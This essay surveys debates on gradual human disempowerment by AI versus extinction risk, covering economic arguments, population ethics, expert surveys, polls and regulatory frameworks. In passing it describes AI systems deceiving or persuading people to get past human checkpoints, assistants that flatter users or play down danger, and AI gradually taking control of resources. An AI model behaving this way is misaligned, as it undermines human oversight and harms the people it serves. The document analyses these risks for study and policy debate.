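Matthew Barnett objected on 30 January 2025 that a group can lose power and still do well. He was commenting on *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit's post presenting the paper to the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that the Industrial Revolution reduced the aristocracy's influence, but individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. He thinks people could likewise trade peacefully with AI systems that have different goals. The systems might also deserve moral consideration, he suggests, in which case letting them gain power could be like letting children grow up.

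Another reader, Ian Turner, asked what people could offer in trade if machines did nearly everything better. Barnett answered that they could live on their property, as retired people do. Turner then asked whether AI systems would earn better returns and end up owning everything. Suppose nobody spends any wealth, and people begin with 95% of it and earn 5% a year, while AI systems begin with 5% and earn 10%. After a century, people own only about 15% of the total, but they are more than 130 times richer than when they started. Barnett and Turner would then both be right, because people would have prospered while losing most of the economy.

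Other writers draw the opposite lesson from the same history. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge points out that a small landowning class dominated almost every society before the Industrial Revolution, then lost that dominance despite having owned most of the wealth. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, adds in an interview with Robert Wiblin that English aristocrats also had political connections and could see what was happening, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth.

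The comparison with aristocrats may be too comforting, because they lost power to other humans, who needed the same food, water and air. AI systems that needed none of these would have less reason to preserve them. Duvenaud's other example is the decline of kings into figureheads, but parts of that history look more like a takeover than a gradual loss. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled in 1688 after William of Orange landed with an army.

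### Owners, voters and honest advisers

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the most thorough case against the argument. Davidson accepts that wages may disappear, but argues that people would still own capital, which AI systems could invest for them. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax them heavily. He also sees no reason why a company would compete better by letting its AI own property. He therefore expects a few people to gain extreme power, which he considers a serious danger but a different one from all of humanity losing power.

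People who lose their jobs still have their votes, although governments could dilute those votes. In one scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), robots join the workforce in 2030 as legal persons who pledge to give their earnings to charity. They become the main producers and consumers, and then a majority of the electorate. But lawmakers would first have to give robots the vote, and human voters would have plenty of opportunity to object.

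Kulveit replies to Davidson that people can keep a formal right after it has stopped giving them any power. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects Britain's taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much it collects or how the government spends the money. Property rights also depend on a state that enforces them. A worker who loses her savings to a thief can keep earning, but someone who lives entirely on dividends may be left with nothing. People without wages would therefore have more to lose if the state stopped protecting them.

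Davidson also asks why powerful people would let themselves lose control. A few dozen people run the American and Chinese governments and the main AI companies. If developers have solved alignment, those leaders will have truthful superintelligent assistants to warn them of the danger and help them coordinate. Kulveit replies that it matters whom such assistants serve. A ministry's AI system might faithfully serve the ministry as an institution, leaving the minister to sign whatever it proposed. If the government's systems served the president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship. Davidson thinks ministers would probably notice the problem and change the system's instructions.

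Leaders might also notice that humans are losing agency and not mind. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggests that some would happily let AI take over in a century in exchange for wealth and power until then. Leaders who did want to coordinate would still have to agree on how to divide the benefits.

Davidson's own attempt to strengthen the argument relies mainly on culture. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs. Businesses gain an advantage by using AI systems that spend some of their resources on worthless aims of their own. People want to feel good about what they do, so they come to believe that AI has a right to its aims, or that the distant future doesn't matter. They also choose assistants that play down the danger. The flattering chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment was popular, which slightly supports this last step.

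Davidson guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This is a rough personal estimate made after a couple of days' work, and it covers only scenarios in which alignment has succeeded. If AI assistants were only moderately trustworthy, their warnings would be less useful.

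Davidson's critique seriously weakens the claim that all human beings would lose power. It is much less reassuring for the billions of people who are not among the few dozen leaders he describes, and a permanent oligarchy could itself be an existential catastrophe.

### Earlier fears about machines

People have long worried that machines would take control. The novelist Samuel Butler raised the possibility in 1863. In *The Technological Society* (1954), the French thinker Jacques Ellul argued that technology had come to develop by its own logic, regardless of what people wanted. Since Butler wrote, most countries have given all adults the vote and people live far longer, so these fears were at least premature.

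Kulveit and colleagues can explain why earlier warnings failed. Factories and computers still needed workers, customers and taxpayers, so ordinary people remained indispensable. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means history cannot confirm their prediction, because no society has yet been able to do without human work. The earlier failures should make us less confident in this warning, but they are not reason enough to dismiss it.

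Davidson finds the slow pace somewhat reassuring because a gradual loss of agency would give people time to study it and respond, perhaps with help from better AI, whereas a takeover might be over before anyone could act. That is a good reason to put sudden dangers first if people will still be able to change course later. But in the imaginary country with the data centres, changing course became more expensive every year.

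### How the slow path could lead to extinction

If the argument succeeds, gradual disempowerment and extinction are both existential catastrophes, but they come about differently. In the empty future, a particular system releases a disease, and the company that built the system could have prevented this by leaving it switched off. In gradual disempowerment, every system may do exactly what its owner asks, so Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual systems with their developers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

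Disempowerment could also end in extinction. Farming takes up more than a third of the world's land, and an economy that no longer served people might use that land for other things. Kulveit and colleagues think people could plausibly die out this way, for lack of resources. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further, writing in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that humans would be unlikely to survive long once AI systems controlled the future and a growing share of its resources. But AI systems that kept even a modest concern for people, or that still obeyed a few human owners, might leave enough land to feed everyone.

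Slow harms could also make a sudden catastrophe more likely. Suppose a superintelligence has a 5% chance of killing everyone if people still run the laboratories, armies and power stations, and a 15% chance if they have already handed these over to AI. If there is an even chance that they will have done so by the time it arrives, the overall risk is 10%, twice what it would be if people were certain to keep control. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds as long as human oversight offers some protection.

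Most individual harms have no such connection to extinction. The lawyer who lets a chatbot run his marriage would matter to this argument only if habits like his became so common that too few people could recognise bad advice from the AI systems that ran their governments.

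## Whether slow harms matter as much as extinction

A slow harm that makes extinction more likely matters partly for that reason. Many critics also think slow harms would matter as much as extinction even if they never killed anyone. To assess that claim, we need to know how bad each danger is, how likely it is, how soon it could happen, whether people could reverse it, and how much anyone can do about it.

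People who disagree about which risk matters more are often thinking of different items on this list. Someone who puts extinction first usually has in mind how bad and how final it would be. Someone who puts job loss first may agree about that, but think job loss is more likely, may already have begun, and is something governments know how to soften. Most rich countries have unemployment benefit, but nobody has a proven method of aligning a superintelligence.

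### What experts expect by 2030

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks from AI. The experts answered in three rounds and read one another's reasons between rounds. They estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe within five years, first if governments and companies took no new precautions and then if they took practical, affordable ones.

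Without new precautions, the average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as an AI system's ability to deceive people or design weapons, and 18% for extreme concentration of power. With precautions, the estimates were 12% and 11%, and the estimate for inequality and unemployment was also 11%. The experts therefore thought precautions would reduce both fast and slow dangers, but that much of each would remain.

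The study set a low threshold for "catastrophe", so its figures do not show that unemployment is as serious as extinction. An outcome could qualify by causing more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage such as the collapse of democratic norms. Hurricane Katrina exceeded the financial threshold, with about $125 billion of damage in 2005. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced probability estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

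The experts also seem to have cared about things that the severity scale missed. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th of 24 risks by severity, but eighth when the experts chose the three risks that worried them most. They may have chosen whatever was in the news, or thought that a loss of judgement is bad in a way that is not measured by counting deaths and dollars.

### Two worked comparisons

Some invented numbers show how much depends on whose losses we count. Suppose that 8 billion people are alive and that each has 40 years left. Together they have 320 billion years of life ahead of them. A 2% chance that AI kills everyone then has an expected cost of

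0.02 × 8 billion × 40 = 6.4 billion years of life.

Now suppose that nobody dies, but slow harms are certain to make everyone's life 2% worse for the same 40 years. The cost is

8 billion × 40 × 0.02 = the equivalent of 6.4 billion years of life.

If concern should be proportional to probability multiplied by badness, the two dangers deserve equal concern. A harm makes a life 2% worse if the person would give up about ten months out of the 40 years to be rid of it. The warehouse picker might well accept that trade, but the columnist who swims while a chatbot writes his articles would think it absurd. No study has measured the loss across a whole population, so 2% could be far too high or too low.

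The calculation also assumes that many small losses can add up to a death. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon challenges this with an example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). A technician is trapped in a television transmitter and getting painful electric shocks, and his colleagues can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Most people would interrupt it no matter how many millions were watching. Anyone who takes the same view of death and mild inconvenience will think the first danger is worse, even though the totals match. But losing a livelihood or a say in public life is more serious than missing part of a match, so Scanlon's example does not show that slow harms in general matter less than extinction.

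The second comparison includes everyone who might ever live. If V is the value of humanity's whole future, a 2% risk of extinction has an expected loss of 0.02 × V. A 20% risk that people permanently lose a tenth of that value, perhaps because they live comfortably but never govern themselves again, would have the same expected loss, since 0.2 × 0.1 × V is also 0.02 × V.

The temporary harm from the first comparison is tiny here relative to the risk of extinction. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical mammal species, and each year is worth the same, then 40 years at 2% below normal lose only 0.8 of a year's value. A 2% risk of extinction is an expected loss of 20,000 years' value, which is 25,000 times as much.

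| Danger | Expected loss, counting people now alive | Expected loss, counting the next million years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of extinction | 6.4 billion years of life | 2% of the total value |
| Certain 2% loss of quality for 40 years | Equivalent of 6.4 billion years | 0.00008% |
| 20% chance of a permanent one-tenth loss, starting now | Equivalent of 6.4 billion years | 2% |

On the longer view, a slow harm can rival extinction only if it is permanent, and permanence is the least certain part of the argument for gradual disempowerment. A temporary harm can still matter by magnifying other threats to humanity, as *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues. If 40 years of weakened judgement raised the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected loss would be 1,000 years' value, far more than the harm itself. Many critics will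 find this an odd reason to care about a translator who has lost her livelihood, because it treats her loss as important mainly for what it might lead to.

### The case for putting extinction first

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and humanity might last for many millions of years. If he was right, the deaths of everyone now alive are only a small part of what makes extinction bad.

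The finality of extinction is a further reason to think it worse, and this reason does not require us to add up the happiness of unborn people. We may be wrong about what makes life good. People in the comfortable future could come to think that their ancestors gave up too much, and some might find a way to take it back. After extinction, nobody could correct the mistake. When we are unsure which of two futures is worse, we therefore have some reason to avoid the one that cannot be reversed. This reason weakens as the slow loss gets harder to reverse, and it would nearly disappear if AI systems could keep people content with their situation for ever.

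*Longtermism* is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that future people count as much as people alive today, so their importance comes from how many of them there could be. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) describe longtermism as the belief that possible future people are more valuable than people alive today, which is unfair to most of its defenders, including MacAskill. Bareis and colleagues also quote a critic called Hyde, who dismisses duties about things a million years away as "utter folly".

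Hyde's complaint is too hasty. Finland has dug a store for nuclear waste deep in its bedrock, designed to stay safe for about 100,000 years. Hardly anyone thinks it would have been fine to let the waste poison people 50,000 years from now. It is harder to say whether we also have a duty to make sure there are people at all.

### People who may never exist

*Person-affecting* views hold that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. On such a view, if AI killed everyone, the 8 billion victims would lose the rest of their lives, but people who were never born would lose nothing. Parfit's reason for seeing a vast difference between the two wars would no longer apply, and the expected loss from a 2% extinction risk would go back to 6.4 billion years of life.

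How much slow harms matter depends on the version of the view. Extinction leaves no later generations to suffer, but the people of the comfortable future will exist, and their lives may be worse than human lives could have been. If we count those losses for a million years, a 20% risk of a permanent one-tenth loss is 25,000 times as bad as the extinction risk, so slow harms easily take priority on this version.

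A stricter version avoids that result by asking whether particular people are worse off than they would otherwise have been. A society run by AI would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a few generations, almost everyone alive would be someone who would never have been born in a self-governing society. If their lives are worth living, the loss of self-government has not made them worse off. Parfit called this the *non-identity problem*. Someone who accepts the stricter version should ignore nearly all effects on distant generations, good or bad, and count only the first column of the table.

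Both versions have consequences that are hard to accept. The looser one implies that it would be better for humanity to die out than to continue forever in slightly worse conditions, provided the people alive at the end do not lose too much. The strict one gives us almost no reason to protect people who will live in 500 years. But the opposing view is awkward too, since it can imply that people ought to have more children whenever those children would be happy.

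Extinction may also harm living people in ways that counting their lost years of life leaves out. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler discusses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has been able to have a baby for 25 years. Nobody dies early, yet people lose heart. Scheffler thinks that much of what we do, from looking for a cure for cancer to writing a novel, would lose its point if nobody lived after us. If he is right, someone who cares only about existing people still has a reason to want humanity to continue. The same reason may apply to self-government. Many parents would be distressed to learn that their great-grandchildren would live in comfort but under the control of a machine.

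Extinction is a serious concern however we answer these questions. With the same invented numbers, a project that reduced the risk from 2% to 1.99% would save an expected 32 million years of life, counting only people now alive. Including future generations strengthens the case for such a project, but the case is already strong without them if the risk is anywhere near 2%.

### Duties to people now

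Some critics reject the method of adding up losses. In their view, a company that sells a manipulative chatbot to lonely teenagers wrongs them, and it cannot make up for this by donating its profits to research on preventing human extinction, however much good that research does.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* applies this to poorer countries. It describes the wealthy people who promote the focus on extinction as "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". Kenya had online misinformation campaigns before modern chatbots existed, and the paper predicts that such disruption will hit the global South hardest. It argues against calling existential risks the most important ones, though not for ignoring them. On this view, it matters who decides which dangers count as global, and few of the people in Nairobi with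 most to lose from AI-driven misinformation were asked to sign the 2023 statement.

The appeal to duty does not clearly favour slow harms, though. A company that exposes 8 billion people to a real risk of death without their consent wrongs them, even if the disaster never happens. We would say the same of a company that risked the lives of a town by running an unsafe chemical plant. Duties are also more useful for working out what a company must not do than for working out how a government should divide its budget. A minister who has wronged nobody still has to decide whether the next £50 million goes to testing dangerous models or retraining translators.

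### Probabilities that nobody can check

All these calculations need a probability of extinction, and many critics think nobody has a well-founded one. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare the argument for putting extinction first to Pascal's wager, which holds that we should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinitely bad hell outweighs every other concern. They point out that people don't live this way. Societies spend little on deflecting asteroids, for example, because a strike is so unlikely.

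The comparison is a good objection to multiplying a minute probability by an infinite loss, but it does not apply to the first worked comparison, which uses a 2% chance and a finite number of years. The asteroid example does not fully support the critics either. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid to test whether it could change the asteroid's path, although the chance of an extinction-sized impact this century is probably below one in a million. *Big bang, low bar* defends the principle behind such spending: the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

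Richards and colleagues have a better argument about timing. They think a hostile superintelligence would need people until machines ran the mines, power stations, chip factories and shipping. Each step towards that would be a checkpoint where people could stop, so they conclude that society can deal with present harms first and return to extinction if the warning signs appear. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply that a superintelligence could get past the later checkpoints by earning money, deceiving people or persuading them to help. The checkpoints before anyone builds a superintelligence look more reliable, but people can use them only if they have prepared, which takes some of the attention that Richards and colleagues want to give to present harms.

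The estimates are often poorly supported. Bareis and colleagues searched two academic databases in September 2024 for work on existential risk from AI. They found 233 entries, and after removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, at least two of the three researchers closely read each of the remaining 81. Many of the papers gave dates or probabilities for events that nobody has observed. One put a 5% chance on human-level AI arriving within a few years and assumed that it would threaten humanity as soon as it existed. Bareis and colleagues suggest that such precise numbers make speculation look like measurement. Hardly any of the papers discussed the chips, energy, money and politics that human-level AI would depend on.

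Their complaint is largely fair, but a badly supported estimate can be too low as well as too high. The review also covers only papers that the two databases listed before October 2024, so it leaves out the technical reports and essays where much of this debate takes place, and everything researchers have since learned from more capable systems.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne try to show that sceptics about extinction rely on speculation too. They identify four main ways humanity could survive the next few thousand years of AI. Scientists might never manage to build extremely powerful AI. Governments might ban it. Its goals might not lead it to destroy us. Or people might reliably detect and disable any systems that would destroy us. Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of the four probabilities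 of failure, each estimated assuming the earlier safeguards have failed.

Someone who gives each of the four safeguards a 50% chance of working should put the chance that all four fail at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. That falls to 0.01% if each has a 90% chance of working, and rises to about 66% if each has a 10% chance. Cappelen and colleagues think the risk is at least 5%. To get below that, a person who is 80% confident that at least one of the first two safeguards will work must be at least 75% confident that one of the other two will. Cappelen and colleagues argue that none of the four deserves that much confidence.

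This is a useful challenge to anyone who dismisses the danger without saying which safeguard will work, but it is not strong evidence for 5% because the inputs are still guesses. The framing may also affect the estimate, since readers shown a list of safeguards may doubt each one, while readers shown the steps a machine would need to take to kill everyone may doubt those steps instead. The 5% figure covers thousands of years, so we cannot compare it directly with Hubinger's 10% for a single decade. It includes loss of autonomy as well as death, but excludes futures where AI systems hold political power and let people run their private lives, so the comfortable future is a borderline case.

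The range is wide enough to reverse the second worked comparison. Suppose the permanent slow loss still has a 20% chance of happening and would still reduce the future's value by a tenth, and let the figures from *AI Survival Stories* stand in for the chance of extinction. At 0.01%, the slow loss deserves 200 times as much concern as extinction, while at 66% extinction deserves about 33 times as much as the slow loss. The 20% and the one-tenth are no better supported than the other numbers, so anyone who distrusts unfounded probabilities has as much reason to discount gradual disempowerment as extinction, though not harms that researchers can already measure.

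### The charge that extinction talk is a distraction

Even if extinction matters more in principle, talking about it might draw attention away from other harms. Richards and colleagues argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, that researchers have limited time, and that money spent on one problem can't be spent on another. They also worry about laws that address one danger but make another worse. For example, restricting the open release of AI models might help contain a rogue system, but it could also protect large companies from competition and make their products harder to inspect.

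Lazar, Howard and Narayanan replied to the Center for AI Safety's statement on the day it appeared, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They argue that other AI risks are as important as extinction and much more urgent. They think people using AI to gain wealth and power are a more likely threat than AI acting alone, and that the industry leaders who signed the statement were proposing rules that would strengthen their own position. They also ask why those leaders did not shut down their data centres if they thought the danger was close. That is a good question about the leaders' sincerity, but people often fail to act on dangers they believe in, as many smokers do.

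Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) renewed the charge after Coxon's resignation. Branko Marcetic argues there that the extinction debate is largely beside the point because AI already does immense harm. He recounts a CNN report about an American military analyst who used a chatbot to help write an assessment of a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot falsely stated that the cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft had taken off to support a boarding party before officials checked the report and called off the operation. Marcetic adds that students who let AI write their essays are graduating without learning to think.

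The story of the ship shows that careless use of a flawed system can be extremely dangerous. But it is a weak example for the distraction charge, because Marcetic himself fears that a war between America and China could go nuclear and threaten the species. A rule that made analysts check chatbots' output would reduce both a present harm and a risk of catastrophe. The harm to his students is a better example of one that might be neglected, since few measures against a rogue superintelligence would help them.

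### An experiment with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the charge in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some people read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

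Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how much they would matter. Headlines about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Belief that AI could cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and showed no clear change in the third, whereas concern about these harms should have fallen if extinction talk were a distraction.

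In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After adjustment for the large number of tests, this difference was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.051). In the third, larger experiment, they rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Together, the results are fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs.

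The experiments are weaker evidence about the effects of months of coverage. Each participant saw one set of headlines, and the experiments took place more than two years before the September 2026 warnings dominated the news. Participants could also give both dangers high ratings, whereas newspapers and parliaments have to divide limited space and time between them.

People in all the groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. More surprisingly, they expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact if they happened. The more likely explanation is that a ten-point scale is too short, since someone who rates mass unemployment a nine can rate the end of the world only slightly higher. But people may really think that widespread job loss would be as bad as a catastrophe for humanity.

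### Laws and money

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against extinction talk distracting individuals from present harms, but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulation. The evidence on those is patchier. Swoboda and colleagues looked for signs that extinction talk had pushed present harms off the agenda, and mostly found none. They cite earlier research showing that organisations working on AI ethics kept their funding as concern about extinction grew. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement.

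Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development, so he has an interest in the answer. The paper's examples also stop in 2024, though later ones fit the same pattern. In autumn 2025 California passed a law on the safety of the most advanced models and, within weeks, another on companion chatbots. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates the use of AI in hiring, lending and education, and sets separate duties for the makers of the most powerful models.

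Bareis and colleagues read the politics differently. They note that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, and they cite critics who think that SB 1047 steered American debate towards speculative threats. Both examples show that extinction reached the political agenda, but not that it displaced other issues.

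A British case supports the charge better. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, so that it could concentrate on the most serious risks. With a limited budget, the government did choose some dangers over others. But the institute's new list of serious risks included fraud and child sexual abuse as well as weapons, so the government was not simply putting extinction ahead of present harms.

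Charitable money for present harms has grown since extinction became a mainstream topic. In November 2023 ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged more than $200 million for work on AI that serves the public interest. Another group announced a $500 million programme in October 2025 to give people more say over AI. These pledges do not show what the foundations would have given without the extinction debate. Both sides are also competing with investors, who put $25.2 billion into generative AI in 2023 alone, according to figures cited by Swoboda and colleagues. That is more than 100 times the first pledge.

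Some critics think that talk of extinction helped attract that investment by making AI sound powerful. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence for this and offer the simpler explanation that ChatGPT impressed investors and alarmed other people at the same time.

### Which harms people fear

Recent American polls show widespread fear of both kinds of danger. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When the pollsters asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Neither option mentioned slow harms, so the answers show more about who people think might cause harm than about which harms they fear.

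Fear of extinction has also become more partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By September 2026 the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%. Both groups had the same evidence about AI, so some of the change probably reflects whom people trust.

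Economic and political harms rank near the top in other polls. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reported in August that job replacement was still the main fear. In October, Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) described a Chapman University survey in which people feared AI's possible effects on politics or the economy more than climate change or running short of money. Devlin's *Down with AI doom* (2026) reports that 70% of people in a King's College London survey in Britain thought it would be difficult or impossible for them to avoid AI. Devlin, who leads the institute that ran the survey, connects this feeling of powerlessness with growing resentment of technology companies.

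When people don't have to choose between protections, they tend to want all of them. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly the same share said so about protecting workers. Polls can't show which danger is worse, since most people have never compared them carefully, but these answers give politicians little excuse for treating the two as competing priorities. "Human control" could also mean either stopping an AI that would kill us or keeping an ordinary say in how we live, and respondents may not have separated the two.

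## Whether slow harms form one category and call for one response

A government that wants to protect people from slow harms has to decide whether it faces one problem or several. The decision affects which ministry gets the money, what a company must test before it releases a model, and what a law forbids. So far, the main reason to group manipulation, weakened judgement, job loss and loss of influence into one category is that they appear together in stories like the comfortable future.

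### What makes a category of harms useful

"Road deaths" is a useful category even though its causes, such as drink, ice and worn brakes, have little in common. Officials can count the deaths in the same way whatever the cause, and voters know which ministry to blame when the number rises. Infectious diseases form a useful category because microbes cause all of them, and because washing hands or isolating patients prevents many of them at once.

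Harms may belong in one category because they share a cause, a measure, a remedy, or a person or organisation with a duty to prevent them. A category can be useful even if its harms don't share all four, as with road deaths. But grouping harms that share none of them would give nobody a reason to act differently.

| Harm | Main cause | Measure | Most direct remedy | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
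| Manipulation | Someone wants votes or money, or training rewards flattery | Change in beliefs or behaviour, against a control group | Bans on deceptive techniques; tests before release | Developers, and the campaigns and firms that use AI |
| Weakened judgement | People hand over tasks and stop practising | Performance without AI | Regular practice without AI | Employers, schools, professional bodies, users |
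| Job loss | AI does the work for less | Hiring, employment and pay | Income support, retraining, trainee posts | Employers and governments |
| Loss of collective influence | Institutions need people less and AI more | No agreed measure | Power to refuse and reverse decisions | Legislatures, but nobody has the whole task |
| **Shared by all four?** | Partly | No | Only slowing AI, and only in part | No |

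The slow harms come closest to forming one category when grouped by cause. Three of the four often begin when people give AI a task that people used to do. A publisher replaces a translator with AI, a doctor lets software look for growths, or a ministry lets a system draft its budget. Manipulation fits less well, because the divorce firms that pay a chatbot company to send them unhappy husbands are using AI to get money out of people, as swindlers did long before computers. Commercial competition contributes to all four harms, but it also drives the race to build superintelligence, so it doesn't distinguish slow harms from sudden ones.

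Human agency is the best candidate for a common measure. Manipulation interferes with people's aims, weak judgement makes them worse at pursuing those aims, and losing a job takes away money and bargaining power. This is a good reason to think that the harms often involve the same kind of loss. But illness, poverty and poor public transport also reduce agency, and losing a job can occasionally increase it, as when a translator uses her redundancy payment to open the bakery she always wanted. There is also no scale for comparing a lost salary with a small shift in a voter's opinions.

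Political scientists have tried to measure collective influence by itself. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with government decisions on 1,779 policy questions. After accounting for the wishes of rich people and organised interests, they found that average citizens had almost no influence. Critics pointed out that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of the questions, so when policy followed the wishes of the rich, it usually matched those of average citizens too.

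Researchers could repeat that comparison every few years to see whether AI was reducing voters' influence, but manipulation could make the results misleading. If AI assistants had taught voters to want whatever the government did, its decisions would match public opinion even if voters had no influence over them. This is a reason to study the two harms together, even though they need different measures.

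### How existing lists sort the harms

The main lists of AI risks mostly keep slow harms apart, though they divide them in different ways. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts manipulation under malicious use, and treats effects on jobs and on human autonomy as two separate systemic risks. The division depends partly on intent, so a campaign to mislead voters comes under malicious use, while the section on autonomy discusses chatbots that tell people what they want to hear.

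The remedies also differ. For jobs, Bengio and colleagues discuss slowing the release of AI to give workers time to adapt, and warn that studies of retraining have mixed results. For autonomy, they describe lessons in using AI well and "reliance drills", which employers can use to check whether staff depend on it too much. They add that people forced to work without AI could lose its benefits, and that many would resist because they use it for convenience.

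Bengio and colleagues do not give the gradual loss of collective influence its own chapter, even though their writing group included David Duvenaud, Raymond Douglas and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who have all argued that slow harms could end in catastrophe. The group also included Tom Davidson, who doubts that argument. In the section on autonomy, Bengio and colleagues mention that individual losses might accumulate until they affect whole societies, but they call this highly speculative and say that researchers have no method for detecting or measuring it. Researchers also do not agree on what autonomy means when people use AI.

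The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hosts a much longer list, the AI Risk Repository, with more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier classifications. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* explains its seven domains and 24 subdomains. One subdomain, "loss of human agency and autonomy", covers both handing over important decisions and becoming "cognitively enfeebled", so it combines weakened judgement with disempowerment. An adjacent subdomain covers overreliance on AI. Manipulation appears in three more subdomains, under malicious actors and the dangerous abilities of AI systems. Job loss and the concentration of power come under another domain, on society and the economy.

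Slattery (2026) argues in *The AI risk repository* that fragmented classification makes it harder to coordinate responses. This is a good reason to share a vocabulary but a weaker reason to merge the harms into one category. The repository lets people search for risks by domain and by cause, including whether a person or an AI system causes the harm and whether it is intentional. A researcher can therefore find connections between job loss and manipulation without treating them as the same harm.

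The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is more selective. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess their most powerful models for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The code includes manipulation because it could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions. Companies must also look for other large-scale risks, such as threats to public mental health and economic security, but they have more discretion over whether to treat these as serious.

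Google DeepMind and OpenAI have moved in opposite directions on manipulation. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for it, meaning a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company took precautions. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists harmful manipulation as one of three kinds of misuse, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The threshold is meant for people who misuse a model to cause large-scale harm. It would probably not cover a chatbot that damaged a million marriages by flattering both partners, because nobody had misused it. The framework has no threshold for job loss or dependence, and Google DeepMind (2026) still described the manipulation threshold as exploratory.

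OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked four dangers: persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons and a model's ability to act independently. When the company assessed its GPT-4o model in 2024, it rated only persuasion above low risk. In April 2025 it took persuasion off the list and chose to rely on usage rules and monitoring instead (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider issue for society and regulators.

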